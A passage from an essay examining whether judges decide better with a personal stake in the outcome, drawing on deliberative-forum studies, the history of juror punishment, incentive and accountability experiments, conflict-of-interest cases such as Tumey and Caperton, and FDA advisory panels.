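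They compared 19 forums using a measure called the Deliberative Reason Index. Before and after a forum, each member sorts some 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree", and ranks a handful of policy options. For every pair of members, the researchers calculate one correlation between their views on the statements and another between their rankings of the options. If *x* is the first correlation and *y* the second, the pair's inconsistency is

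|*x* − *y*| / √2,

which is the distance from the line on a graph where the two are equal. The smaller these distances are across all pairs, the higher the group's index.

Two residents who agree about the boiler's age, safety and cost might have a correlation of 0.7 on the statements. If they then rank the options in nearly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.7, their inconsistency is 0.99. If they disagree as much about the facts as about the options, their inconsistency is 0. The index is therefore higher when people's conclusions follow from their reasons in a way that the group shares, even if they disagree. In an Australian forum on a road through the Daintree rainforest, the index rose from −0.07 to 0.49.

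The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums. In the statistical model, taking part raised it by about 0.12 on average. Niemeyer and colleagues graded each forum's expected policy impact from 1, for no link to any decision, to 5, for a decision that takes effect directly. On its own, expected impact made practically no difference, as each extra level changed the index by −0.002, with a standard error of 0.03. Exercises at the start that built trust and helped members set their own rules had a much larger effect.

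Impact did appear to matter once they took account of complexity, which they scored from 1 to 4 according to how broad, technical and geographically wide the issue was. Their estimates imply that each extra level of impact changes the index by

0.377 − 0.127 × complexity.

The gain is 0.25 for the simplest issues, falls to about zero at a complexity of 3, and becomes a loss of 0.13 at 4. Influence over policy seems to help people reason about simple questions and hinder them on complicated ones. However, only the highest and lowest levels of impact differ significantly from each other.

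Even the comparison between the most and least powerful forums is based on only three cases. The only forum with the power to decide, about a bridge in Fremantle, had the lowest complexity score. The two forums without any impact scored 3 and 3.5 for complexity. The study therefore has no example of a powerful forum with a complicated issue or a powerless forum with a simple one, so the model's estimates for both are extrapolations.

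Niemeyer and colleagues attribute the harm to strategic behaviour, citing a forum on climate change. Its most sceptical members behaved strategically while decision-makers were in the room, and left once they realised they would not win. But this was one of the two forums the researchers graded as having no impact, so it is a better example of how an audience can affect members than of how power can.

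### Who bears the consequences

In nearly all of this research, the verdict's consequences fall on people other than the judges. The Illinois defendants could go to prison, the accused students could face punishment and the charity could lose money. The experiments compare verdicts that have consequences with verdicts that don't, but hardly ever compare judges who will live under a verdict with judges who won't. Gupta and colleagues told AI judges what their verdicts would cause, but those consequences also fell on others.

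In the boiler case, a direct test of whether judges need a stake would compare two panels whose orders the landlord must obey, one made up of residents who are staying and the other of outsiders. The jury experiments instead resemble a comparison between outsiders who can order a new boiler and outsiders who are only practising. If the outsiders with power worked harder, this would count against the idea that judges need to live with the outcome, because concern for the residents would have been enough to motivate them.

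In some research on gambling, the person deciding does bear the consequences. Kühberger and colleagues (2002) found that people made similar choices whether the payoffs were real or hypothetical. But choosing between gambles requires no study of evidence, so we can infer little from it about whether a judge would read a long file. Bornstein and McCabe suggest rewarding mock jurors for good performance or making them accountable, which would change the consequences for the jurors themselves.

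Kaplan and Krupa's experiment came closer to giving jurors a personal stake, because the accused had allegedly cheated on an exam that the jurors had also taken. Kaplan and Krupa suggested that this made the jurors more willing to convict, since somebody might have escaped an exam that everyone else had to take. If so, the personal connection encouraged resentment more than careful judgment, especially as the extra convictions came when the evidence was weak.

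Niemeyer and colleagues also offer a rough comparison between people with different stakes, because two of their projects ran separate forums for ordinary citizens and for stakeholders, meaning people with an established interest in the issue. In one, on a biobank in Western Australia, the citizens' index rose from 0.21 to 0.50, while the stakeholders' fell from 0.33 to 0.27. In the other, on forests, the citizens' index rose from 0.36 to 0.50 and the stakeholders' from 0.41 to 0.48. This is only weak evidence for cold deliberation over hot, because each forum supplied at most 16 sets of answers, and stakeholders may also differ from other citizens in how much they already know and how publicly they have committed to a position.

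## Does paying for mistakes, or having to explain them, improve judgement?

English jurors could once be punished severely for their mistakes. From the Middle Ages, the loser of a civil case could seek a writ of attaint, which brought the verdict before a larger jury, usually of twenty-four. If the larger jury found the verdict false, the original jurors could go to prison, forfeit their goods and permanently lose the right to testify in court. Medieval courts expected jurors to know the facts of a local dispute already, so a false verdict looked like perjury. Once jurors came to rely on witnesses, honest jurors could easily be wrong, and punishing them so harshly was harder to defend.

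### Attaint and Bushell's Case

Attaint gave jurors a stake in matching a larger jury's opinion rather than in being right, because the courts had no independent way to check a verdict. A juror who wanted to avoid punishment had to guess what twenty-four other people would think. Suppose a juror is 80% sure that a disputed field belongs to a tenant, but expects a larger jury to side with the local lord 70% of the time. If the loser always seeks a writ, finding for the tenant carries a 70% risk of punishment and finding for the lord only 30%, so the juror is safer giving the verdict they believe to be false.

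Sir Thomas Smith, an Elizabethan statesman, wrote that attaints were rare because gentlemen called to the larger jury would rather pay a small fine than turn up and disgrace their neighbours. In 1757 the judge Lord Mansfield called the writ of attaint "a mere Sound", in a passage quoted in the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Legal Papers of John Adams, volume 1*. Mansfield thought civil juries could not survive unless courts could order new trials, which correct a bad verdict without punishing anyone. Parliament abolished attaint in 1825.

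Attaint was of little use to the Crown when a criminal jury acquitted, but the authorities had other ways to punish jurors. The Star Chamber, a court of royal councillors, often treated an acquittal as corrupt if it thought the evidence showed guilt, according to the encyclopedia entry *Bushell's Case 6 State Trials 999 (1670)*. Judges later fined jurors directly.

The practice of punishing jurors for their verdicts led to a confrontation in 1670, when the Quakers William Penn and William Mead stood trial in London for unlawful assembly. At first the jury would find Penn guilty only of speaking. Deseret News' *1670 case solidified a sacred precedent* recounts that the court sent the jurors back without food, drink, fire or tobacco, and that the mayor threatened to cut the nose of one of them, Edward Bushell. *Early Friends' Experience with Juries* adds that another judge threatened to have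 them carted about the City. When the jurors acquitted both men, the court fined each of them 40 marks (about £27) and ordered them jailed until they paid. Eight agreed to pay, but Bushell and three others refused.

Bushell challenged his imprisonment in the Court of Common Pleas. The Court of King's Bench, where such a case would normally have gone, had already ruled that judges could fine jurors, according to the London barristers' chambers 6KBW. Sir John Vaughan, the Chief Justice of Common Pleas, held that a judge may not fine or imprison jurors for a verdict that contradicts the judge's view of the evidence or directions on the law. Vaughan reasoned that two honest people can draw different conclusions from the same testimony, and that a jury would serve no purpose if it had to adopt the judge's conclusion.

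The fines had given jurors a stake in agreeing with the judge, which amounted to a stake in the result when he had made it obvious which verdict he wanted. Penn's jurors acquitted anyway, but they are famous because they held out, and nobody can count the juries that gave in. The law had stopped punishing jurors for reaching the wrong verdict, but it could still punish them for corruption, such as taking bribes.

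### What money buys

Modern researchers usually reward right answers instead of punishing wrong ones. In *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much people could earn by performing well. The most common result was that pay made no difference to average performance, although it often made performance less erratic. They gathered the studies informally, so their count is only a rough guide. They also point out that university ethics committees object to experiments in which participants lose money, so researchers know little about whether penalties work differently from rewards.

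They compare thinking to production in a factory. Effort is the labour, and knowledge and technique are the capital. Pay can increase effort immediately, but it can't quickly give people a technique they lack.

Two experiments show how much the effect of payment depends on the task. Libby and Lipe (1992) asked people to remember 28 checks that an accountant might look for in an audit. People who earned money for each item worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 items on average, compared with 9.8 for people on a flat fee. When they only had to recognise the items on a list, the averages were 16.3 and 15.8. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people to predict from students' grades which had won honours, and gave them a formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed it and got 66% right. Participants who earned 10 cents a prediction tended to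 abandon it for their own judgement, and got 63% right.

Most experimenters can afford only small bonuses, which leaves open whether people would think properly if enough money were at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Biases* by giving 1,236 students in Nairobi puzzles that people often get wrong in predictable ways. Some could earn $1.30 for a correct answer and others $130, more than the typical participant's monthly income.

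| Puzzle | Extra time with the large bonus | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with a tempting wrong answer | 35% | 38% | +10 points |
| Judging a probability from percentages | 47% | 11% | −3 points |
| Judging a probability from counts of people | 52% | 25% | +8 points |
| Checking a rule about coloured cards | 30% | 19% | −5 points |
| Checking a rule about underage drinking | 28% | 59% | +3 points |

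Only the improvement in arithmetic was statistically significant. In a sixth task, students saw an irrelevant number and then made numerical estimates. The large bonus made them take 24% longer, but the number influenced their estimates just as much. Across all the tasks, students spent 39% longer on each question with the large bonus than with the small one. The small bonus did not measurably change their time compared with no bonus.

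One of the probability questions shows why more time may not help. One per cent of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers, but also gives a positive result to 9.6% of women without cancer. Participants had to estimate the probability that a woman with a positive result has the disease. Out of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer will test positive, and so will about 95 of the 990 without it. The answer is 8 out of 103, or about 7.8%. Somebody who doesn't think to count the false positives could spend ten minutes on the question and still answer 80%.

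Enke and colleagues conclude that many such errors come from looking at a problem in the wrong way, not from laziness. Among students with the same bonus, spending an extra minute on a question was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of getting it right. In the effort condition, *G* was small, so the larger stake led students to spend more time but did little to improve their answers. The results are more precise for some tasks than for others. They rule out an improvement from the larger stake of more than about 4 points on the percentage version of the probability questions, but are compatible with an improvement of up to 18 points on the version with counts.

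So a stake can make people more careful without making them more accurate. But these puzzles took minutes and fitted on a screen, whereas a juror may go wrong by missing something on the fourth day of testimony. The memory experiment suggests that paid judges would make fewer mistakes of that kind. Camerer and Hogarth add that laboratory studies may understate the effect of incentives, because people outside the laboratory can take classes, practise or seek advice. A resident who could lose £4,000 over a bad boiler verdict might worry about the engineer's failure statistics without understanding them any better, but would have a good reason to phone someone who does understand them.

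### Legislators with sons

Some members of the US Congress who voted on conscription had much more at stake than money, because their sons could be drafted. In *No Kin in the Game*, McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017) compared them with members whose children of the same age were daughters, since only men faced the draft. They identified 248 votes on conscription between 1917 and 1974, and could tell which side favoured the draft in 140.

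Legislators with draft-age sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription than those with daughters of the same age, when average support was 58%. A child's sex is close to random, so differences in ideology are unlikely to explain the gap. The two groups did not vote differently on matters unrelated to the draft. Among legislators with one son, those whose son was just over the draft age limit were about 19 points more likely to support conscription than those whose son was just under it.

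A father who fears for his son might study the war more closely and conclude that the draft is a mistake. If so, what he learned should still influence him after his son is safe. McGuirk and colleagues therefore looked at how legislators' support for conscription changed when their youngest son passed the upper age limit. Within a year, support rose by about 12 points compared with legislators whose youngest child was a daughter. They take this as evidence of self-interest, because legislators who had learned something about the draft would be unlikely to forget it when their sons became too old to serve. The one-year estimate is imprecise, but support was also about 12 points higher three years after the son passed the age limit.

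It is harder to say whether the exposed legislators voted better. Every family with a draft-age son faced the same danger, and a legislator without one could easily give it too little weight. During the First World War, one congressman proposed making members of Congress subject to the draft themselves, and another said it would be cowardly to declare war and "then send young boys to do the fighting". On this view, exposure corrected a bias, but it could also introduce one if a legislator gave one son more weight than the country's defence. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that 30 of the 88 votes won by supporters of conscription would have gone the other way if every legislator had been exposed. Whether that would have been an improvement depends on whether the country needed the soldiers, a question with no known right answer to check the votes against.

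Legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election during the First World War, when conscription was popular, but not during the Cold War, when it was unpopular. Voters may simply have rewarded legislators who agreed with them, so the election results don't show whether having a son at risk improved a legislator's judgement.

### Doctors as patients

Doctors make the kinds of choices for patients that they may one day face themselves. *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves* (Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher, 2011) describes an experiment in which American primary care doctors each considered one of two imaginary cases. In both cases, one treatment gave a better chance of survival but risked unpleasant side effects. The researchers randomly assigned doctors to say either what they would recommend to a patient or what they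 would choose if they were the patient.

In the colon cancer case, 37.8% of doctors chose the treatment with the higher death rate for themselves, but only 24.5% recommended it. In a case about avian influenza, the figures were 62.9% and 48.5%. So imagining themselves as the patient made doctors more willing to risk death to avoid side effects.

Ubel thinks doctors may make better decisions when they recommend a treatment to a patient than when they choose one for themselves. He told Medical Xpress (*Doctors recommend different treatments for patients than for themselves*, 2011) that people in his team's research rated living with a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen for waste) or with paralysis as better than dying. By that standard, a doctor who accepts a higher risk of death to avoid side effects has let a strong emotion override a considered preference. But Ubel also told American Medical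 News (2011) that dispassionate recommendations are not always better. In the same article, Timothy Quill, a palliative care specialist, stressed that a sound recommendation must consider the patient's concerns and values, which may differ from the doctor's.

None of these doctors was ill, so the experiment shows only the effect of imagining a stake. It also doesn't show that giving advice makes people calmer. A doctor might recommend the treatment with fewer deaths because a death is harder to explain to a family or a court than a side effect. Accountability, rather than calmness, would then explain the difference.

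Cancer researchers have interpreted a similar gap in the opposite way. Mackillop, Ward and O'Sullivan (1986), in *The use of expert surrogates to evaluate clinical trials*, asked 118 Ontario doctors who treated lung cancer whether they would join various trials if they had the disease. Between 11% and 64% would agree, depending on the trial. Mackillop and colleagues concluded that some patients were receiving experimental treatments whose risks experts would not accept for themselves, and suggested that ethics boards could use doctors' own choices as a check before a trial began. Moore, O'Sullivan and Tannock (1990), in *Are treatment strategies of urologic oncologists influenced*, found that 29% of the urological cancer specialists they surveyed were willing to enter trials themselves, while 45% were willing to offer them to patients.

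Doctors' reluctance is informative because they know more than patients about what a treatment involves. It doesn't prove that a trial is bad, since a doctor may firmly prefer one treatment when the evidence supports neither. Facing the consequences themselves also doesn't always make people more cautious. In *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment*, 7% of doctors would accept an intensive drug with a 1% chance of benefit for themselves, but only 3% would recommend it to patients. Healthy members of the public were more willing to recommend the drug (21%) than to accept it for themselves (10%).

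### Having to explain

Accountability might make judges more careful without giving them anything to gain from either side. Bornstein and McCabe write that people who have to justify their decisions think in a more rational and complex way. They cite Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, but that review found that only particular kinds of accountability encourage self-critical thinking, and that more thinking does not always produce better judgement.

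Having to explain a judgement helps more when people know about it before they form an opinion. They then tend to examine the evidence, whereas people who find out afterwards tend to defend what they have already decided. It also helps if they don't know what the audience thinks. If the outsider in the boiler case knows that only the residents' association will read the reasons, and that it wants a new boiler, it will be easiest to write reasons for a new boiler. Lerner and Tetlock add that the audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, be more interested in the reasoning than in any particular conclusion, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

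Real audiences often fail these tests. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information. Even an ideal audience can lead people to rely on irrelevant information. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) found that irrelevant details influenced the predictions of accountable participants more than those of other participants.

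It also matters whether people have to answer for how they reached a judgement or for how it turned out. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that answering for the process improved calibration, meaning that events people gave a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. Answering for the outcome did not help, and made judgements more erratic. This fits the experiments with money, because answering for the outcome is also a stake in being right. Having to describe a method at least requires people to have one, while they can be under pressure to be correct without knowing what to do differently.

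A later paper, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011), reports three studies in which process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability in simple tasks but not in complex ones. In the simple tasks, each clue counted separately towards the answer, as if every year of a boiler's age and every past repair added a fixed amount to the chance of failure. In the complex tasks, the meaning of one clue depended on the others, just as a noisy pump might be harmless in a new boiler but a warning sign in an old one. Having to explain themselves helped people work out how much weight to give each clue, which is little use when that weight changes with the other clues.

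A further test, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017), found no benefit. Requiring reasons therefore seems a less dependable remedy than the early studies suggested. Reasons may still be valuable to the losing party, or to an appeal court looking for errors, even when writing them doesn't make the judge more accurate.

### Jurors who think somebody else will decide

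Judges may also become less careful if they believe somebody else will correct their mistakes. In *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), a defence lawyer asked jurors to spare a murderer's life and reminded them how grave their decision was. The prosecutor replied that their decision was not final, because the state's supreme court would automatically review a death sentence. The jurors sentenced the man to death, but the US Supreme Court set the sentence aside, holding that a death sentence cannot rest on the decision of jurors who have been led to believe the responsibility lies elsewhere.

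The prosecutor was right that a review would take place, but the remark misled jurors about what it would involve. An appeal court works from a written record and presumes that the jury chose correctly, so if the jurors leave the hard question to the appeal court, nobody answers it. The Supreme Court also saw a risk of bias. Unsure jurors might vote for death to express their disgust at the crime, trusting a higher court to correct them if they went too far. Jurors who wanted to hand over the decision could do so only by choosing death, because a life sentence would not receive the same review.

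In the effort condition, the prosecutor's remark lowers the jurors' estimate of *P*, the chance that their own decision settles the matter. It may also weaken their sense of duty. But the Court was predicting how jurors would react, and could not know whether these twelve would have chosen a life sentence without the remark.

Shifting responsibility away from jurors does not always make them harsher. In Kaplan and Krupa's study, students were most lenient when an authority controlled a severe penalty. They may have feared that the authority would be too harsh, whereas jurors who expect a higher court to correct an overly harsh decision have less reason to be lenient.

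## Why a stake in the result disqualifies a judge

Jurors may care too little about their own verdict if they leave the hard question to a higher court. A much older legal rule, that nobody may judge their own cause, deals with judges who may care too much about which side wins. At its simplest, it stops litigants from deciding their own lawsuits. Courts also apply it to judges who are not parties but would gain if one side won, so they have had to decide how large a gain is too large and what to do when every available judge stands to gain.

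### A mayor who earned money by convicting

In the early 1920s, the mayor of North College Hill, an Ohio village of 1,104 people, ran what residents called the Liquor Court. State law let him try alcohol offences committed anywhere in the county, which had more than half a million inhabitants, and he sat without a jury. He fined a man named Tumey $100 for possessing alcohol and ordered him to stay in prison until he paid. The mayor received $12 in costs on top of his salary for convicting Tumey, and would have received nothing extra for acquitting him.

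In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It objected to the mayor's fees, which had totaled $696.35 in about seven months, and to his responsibility for the village's finances. In the same period, the fines had brought the village $4,471.25 for general use, or about $4 per resident. When most of the voters petitioned against the arrangement, the mayor replied that he would keep the court going if the village needed the money.

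Ohio argued that the $12 the mayor earned by convicting Tumey was too little to sway a judge. Its lawyers added that he would have earned the same whatever fine he imposed, and that he had given Tumey the smallest one. The Court accepted that some mayors would ignore the money, but held that a procedure is unfair if it offers "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to favour one side. A defendant therefore does not have to prove that the judge gave in to temptation, which would rarely be possible because a conviction made for the money looks the same as an honest one.

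Paying the mayor the same fee for every case would have removed the temptation to convict without reducing his income. As the Court noted, an English law of 1388 paid justices of the peace four shillings a day whatever they decided. Virginia paid its minor courts half the usual fee when they acquitted, so with a $12 fee, a conviction would still earn $6 more than an acquittal.

The English common law disqualified judges for much smaller interests than the mayor's. An order by two justices removing a poor person from a parish was void if one of them lived there, because he paid the local tax that supported the poor. American courts found this too strict for cities, where it could disqualify every resident. In a South Carolina case that the Supreme Court discussed, a Charleston judge had tried a non-resident who faced a fine of up to $20. The state court dismissed the objection that the judge,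 as a citizen of Charleston, would benefit from the fine, because his share among thousands of citizens was too small to influence him.

The citizens of Charleston and the villagers of North College Hill both stood to gain at an outsider's expense. But the villagers had much more to gain, and their mayor could look for defendants across the whole county. The Supreme Court applied the *Tumey* principles to another Ohio mayor's court in 1972.

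### A judge's benefactor

A judge may favour one side without gaining anything from its victory. In 2002 a West Virginia jury awarded $50 million against the A.T. Massey Coal Company for driving a smaller mining business into bankruptcy. Before the state's highest court heard the appeal, Massey's chief executive spent about $3 million to help elect Brent Benjamin to that court, according to *Caperton v. Massey*, a case summary by the American free-speech organisation FIRE. Benjamin won, refused to withdraw from the case and joined the majority that overturned the award.

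In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Benjamin should have withdrawn. Benjamin already had the job and the verdict would not change his salary, but the majority still thought the risk of bias was too high. It called the case exceptional, however, and said that most campaign contributions would not disqualify a judge.

A.T. Massey Coal Company had argued that a supposed "debt of gratitude" was not enough to disqualify Benjamin. It pointed out in its brief that its chief executive had given only $1,000 directly to Benjamin's campaign, and that Benjamin had voted against Massey affiliates in at least five other cases, one of them over a judgment almost five times as large as the one in this case. This record is some evidence that Benjamin could be impartial. But the majority preferred an objective test partly because judges may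 misread their own motives, in which case even a sincere assurance of impartiality is weak evidence.

### When every judge has a stake

Someone else could have replaced the judges in the cases so far. Replacement was impossible in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Will* (1980), in which federal judges sued over their own pay. Congress had stopped or reduced cost-of-living increases for senior officials, including judges, in four consecutive years. The judges argued that this violated the Constitution, which forbids Congress to reduce a federal judge's pay.

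A federal statute requires judges to withdraw from any case in which they have a financial interest. In this case, it would have disqualified every federal judge, including the Supreme Court justices. The Court relied on the rule of necessity, which allows an interested judge to hear a case if nobody else can. It held that Congress may cancel a pay increase before it takes effect but not afterwards, so the judges won for two of the years and lost for the other two.

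A split decision doesn't prove the justices were impartial, since a disinterested court might have given the judges nothing. The argument for the rule of necessity is that a possibly biased hearing is better than none, not that a stake becomes harmless when every judge has it. All the justices stood to gain from the same outcome, so adding more of them would not have cancelled the bias. Even the government, which had the most to fear from such a bias, relied on the rule in a later dispute over judges' pay. The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the United States* argued that only the Supreme Court could reconsider the precedent in question.

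### How people misjudge their own case

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) gives reason to doubt that honest people can set their interests aside. If they could, the rule would be stricter than necessary. The researchers gave 98 business students 27 pages of evidence about a collision between a car and a motorcycle, and randomly assigned each to play either the injured plaintiff, who was claiming $100,000, or the defendant. The students knew that a judge had read the same pages and set an award, and they earned money or course credit if they guessed it closely. They then had 30 minutes to negotiate a settlement, with legal fees added every five minutes. If they didn't agree, the judge's award of $30,560 would apply.

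On average, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than the defendants they were paired with. Both sides were rewarded for accuracy and had nothing to gain from a biased guess, but the bias remained. Rewarding accuracy may therefore fail to correct the bias that comes from having a stake in the result, at least when the reward is modest.

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of the evidence. The plaintiff may dwell on the driver's mistakes and the defendant on the motorcyclist's, so each concludes that the evidence favors them. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated an earlier version of the experiment and obtained largely similar results.

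Some of the students had to list the weaknesses of their own case before they guessed and negotiated. The average gap between their guesses fell to $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero, and only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the other pairs. In earlier work by the same team, telling people about the bias had no effect. The people who were told expected it in their opponents but thought they were immune. This is a problem for any system that lets judges decide whether they are too biased to sit.

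But the students were litigants, not judges, and they had a side to argue as well as a stake. Taking a side can be enough to bias people. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settling lawsuits, describes an experiment in which Eigen and Listokin randomly assigned law students to sides in a practice appeal. These students tended to think the evidence and moral arguments strongly supported their own side. The article also reports that psychologists give a defendant a higher risk score when they believe the prosecution, rather than the defence, has hired them.

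### Parties and spectators

Other experiments ask people to divide money fairly. In one by Messick and Sentis (1979), which Babcock and colleagues describe, participants imagined that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten, then said what the second person should earn. On average, those cast as the ten-hour worker thought $35.24 was fair, while those cast as the seven-hour worker thought $30.29 was.

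Two principles of fairness are plausible here. Equal pay for each hour would give the longer worker $35.71, and equal pay for each person would give $25. The ten-hour workers' average is close to $35.71, and the seven-hour workers' average is almost exactly halfway between the two figures. So the workers could favour themselves without abandoning fairness, by choosing the principle that suited them or giving it more weight.

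In Konow (2000), some people divided money between themselves and a partner, while spectators received a fixed fee and divided money between two strangers. When the strangers had earned different amounts through their own work, spectators tended to divide the money in proportion to that work. People with a share in the money tended to keep more for themselves. Some of this bias persisted when people who had favoured themselves later acted as spectators, so removing a judge's stake may not immediately make the judge impartial.

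A stake in the result doesn't always change what people consider fair. In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) had participants choose between safe and risky options, then had either the participants or spectators redistribute the winnings. In both groups, most people favoured some redistribution, and many distinguished inequalities due to luck from those due to choices. So a party may agree with a spectator about the principle and still apply it in their own favour.

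### Judges who face an election

Elections give judges a reason to prefer one verdict even when the parties have nothing to offer them. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, studied 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Every ten years, voters there decide whether to keep each trial judge in office, with no opponent on the ballot. Judges in the same district often face the vote in different years, so Huber and Gordon could separate the effect of an approaching election from that of the calendar year.

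Judges gave longer sentences as their elections approached. Huber and Gordon estimate that this added at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of prison time. That averages about 1 to 1.5 months per case across all the cases, but the increase was concentrated among defendants whose judges were soon up for election.

Their explanation is that voters know little about most sentences and hear mainly about the ones that seem too short. If a judge releases somebody early and that person commits another crime, the crime makes the news. If a judge imprisons somebody for too long, hardly anyone notices, since most convicts claim their sentence is too harsh. Judges almost always keep their jobs, but a single notorious case can end a career. A Chicago judge lost an election in 1986 after acquitting a man accused of attacking a police officer.

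Huber and Gordon found that the evidence fitted their own theory better than the more favourable interpretation that elections make lenient judges sentence as the public would like. If that interpretation were right, unusually harsh judges should become more lenient. The sentences the public would like also depend on what it knows. In an experiment by Roberts and Edwards (1989), almost everyone who read a newspaper account of a sentence wanted a harsher one, but far fewer of those who read a detailed account of the court proceedings did.

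No one knows the correct length for a sentence, so the sentences judges gave when an election was further away may have been too short. But a robber's punishment shouldn't depend on how soon the judge faces the voters. Elections hold judges accountable, and here that accountability gives them a stake in the result, because voters punish them only for sentences that are too short.

### Drug panels and their ties to industry

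The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks panels of outside experts whether it should approve a drug. Many of these experts consult or do research for drug companies, or own shares in them. Pham-Kanter (2014) compared the financial interests of 1,379 panel members with 15,739 of their votes, cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a favourable vote among members who have a given tie with the odds among members who have none. The odds are the chance of a favourable vote divided by the chance of an unfavourable one. The last column shows what each ratio would mean if members without ties voted for the drug's maker half the time.

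| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the drug's maker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| The maker and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Only the maker | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, only for the maker | 4.97 | 83% |

The differences in the last two rows are statistically significant, but the one in the second row is not. We would expect this if a stake did less harm when spread over several sides. A doctor who consults for one company may gain from its success, but if the doctor also consults for its rivals, losses there may offset the gain.

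The study found a bias among members tied only to the maker and not among members with ties to several companies, but it did not establish that the two groups differ. Based on its figures, the true odds ratio for members with ties to several companies could plausibly be from about 0.8 to 1.75, a range that includes the 1.49 for members tied only to the maker.

The groups may also contain different kinds of people. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media, a publisher for health professionals, that members with several ties might depend less on any one company, or might be more expert or more sceptical to begin with. Companies may invite doctors onto their advisory boards because those doctors already like their drugs. Pham-Kanter also warned that if regulators trusted members with many ties, a biased doctor could add more ties to hide the bias. A count of ties would not show that a doctor had taken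 $50,000 from one company and $1,000 from each of three others.

Financial disclosures can also miss a stake. Some patient and consumer representatives on panels belong to organisations that drug companies fund. The FDA has paid less attention to these conflicts than to those of its scientific members, according to *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026).

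### What exclusion costs

People with a stake in a question often know the most about it. The landlord in the boiler case has probably dealt with the boiler for years, and the boiler seller can recognise a failing heat exchanger. FDA staff and former panel members interviewed by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies, generally agreed that the experts the FDA wanted were the same ones companies wanted for research. If a tie to industry is partly a sign of expertise, a panel without such ties may be impartial but poorly informed.

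In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found that after Congress restricted participation by members with conflicts of interest, the average expertise of FDA panels fell sharply. Votes for approval increased, although supporters of the restriction had hoped to reduce a bias towards approval. Members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but less likely to under a broader one. Members' expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better than their conflicts did.

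An earlier report, *FDA Advisory Committees* (Golec and Cooper, 2015), used the agency's final decisions as a benchmark. When the FDA approved a drug, panel members with conflicts of interest were about 40% less likely than others to have voted against it. Golec and Cooper take this as a sign that excluding them could lower the quality of the panels. However, a member who voted for every drug would never disagree with an approval, so the figure could also reflect a bias towards approval. The FDA's decisions are also a poor benchmark because the panels influence them. According to a talk reported by AJMC, a medical journal, the agency turned down 67% of the drugs that panels voted against. The institute that published the report had a Pfizer lawyer among its overseers, which is the kind of tie at issue here, though it does not make the findings wrong.

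*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* reviews 18 studies and finds mixed evidence on whether members' conflicts affect their votes. That evidence doesn't justify concluding that every tie biases votes, or that none does. Advisory-board seats appear much more worrying than research contracts with several companies.

Organisers can also reduce the loss of expertise without letting people with a stake vote. The GAO thought the FDA might have eased its shortage by searching more widely instead of relying on word of mouth. The landlord and the seller can give evidence to the boiler panel and answer its questions, but leave the decision to others. This works less well if the panel can't understand their evidence without an expert of its own. The FDA can grant a waiver in such cases, though it seldom needs to. At 17 meetings of committees that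 discuss opioids between 2018 and 2025, the agency excluded members 15 times and granted one waiver for needed expertise, according to a later GAO report.

### One-sided and shared stakes

A stake pulls a judge towards one side to the extent that the judge gains more if that side wins than if it loses. Suppose a member of the boiler panel owns shares in both the seller's firm and the landlord's. An order to replace the boiler would earn the member £1,000 through the first holding and cost £1,000 through the second, so the member has no financial reason to prefer either side.

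Such a member also has no financial reason to read the file, because being right pays no more than being wrong. Evenly spread interests can make a judge impartial, but they don't encourage care. The resident who stays loses money from either mistake and so gains from studying the evidence.

A panel can be biased even when all its members have the same stake. If every panel member is moving out next month, they all want to keep the old boiler, and a unanimous vote to keep it is little evidence that it should be kept. The justices in *Will* shared a stake like this. A shared stake is much safer when every member would suffer from a mistake in either direction. None of the experiments or voting records above tests such a stake directly, but they show why it should differ from a one-sided stake. The mayor, the litigants and the advisory-board members all stood to gain from one side's victory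 whether or not that side was right.

The landlord pays half of the bill, so even the residents who stay are slightly biased towards replacement. Splitting the bill so that each household paid £2,000 and the landlord paid £20,000 would correct this, because the residents would then gain from a new boiler only when the old one was more likely than not to be failing, which is also the building's standard.

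## Must a judge be someone who could be judged?

The arguments so far have been about whether a stake makes a judge better or worse at judging. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue instead that some decisions should stay with people even if machines become more accurate, because people who judge others can themselves be judged, unlike machines.

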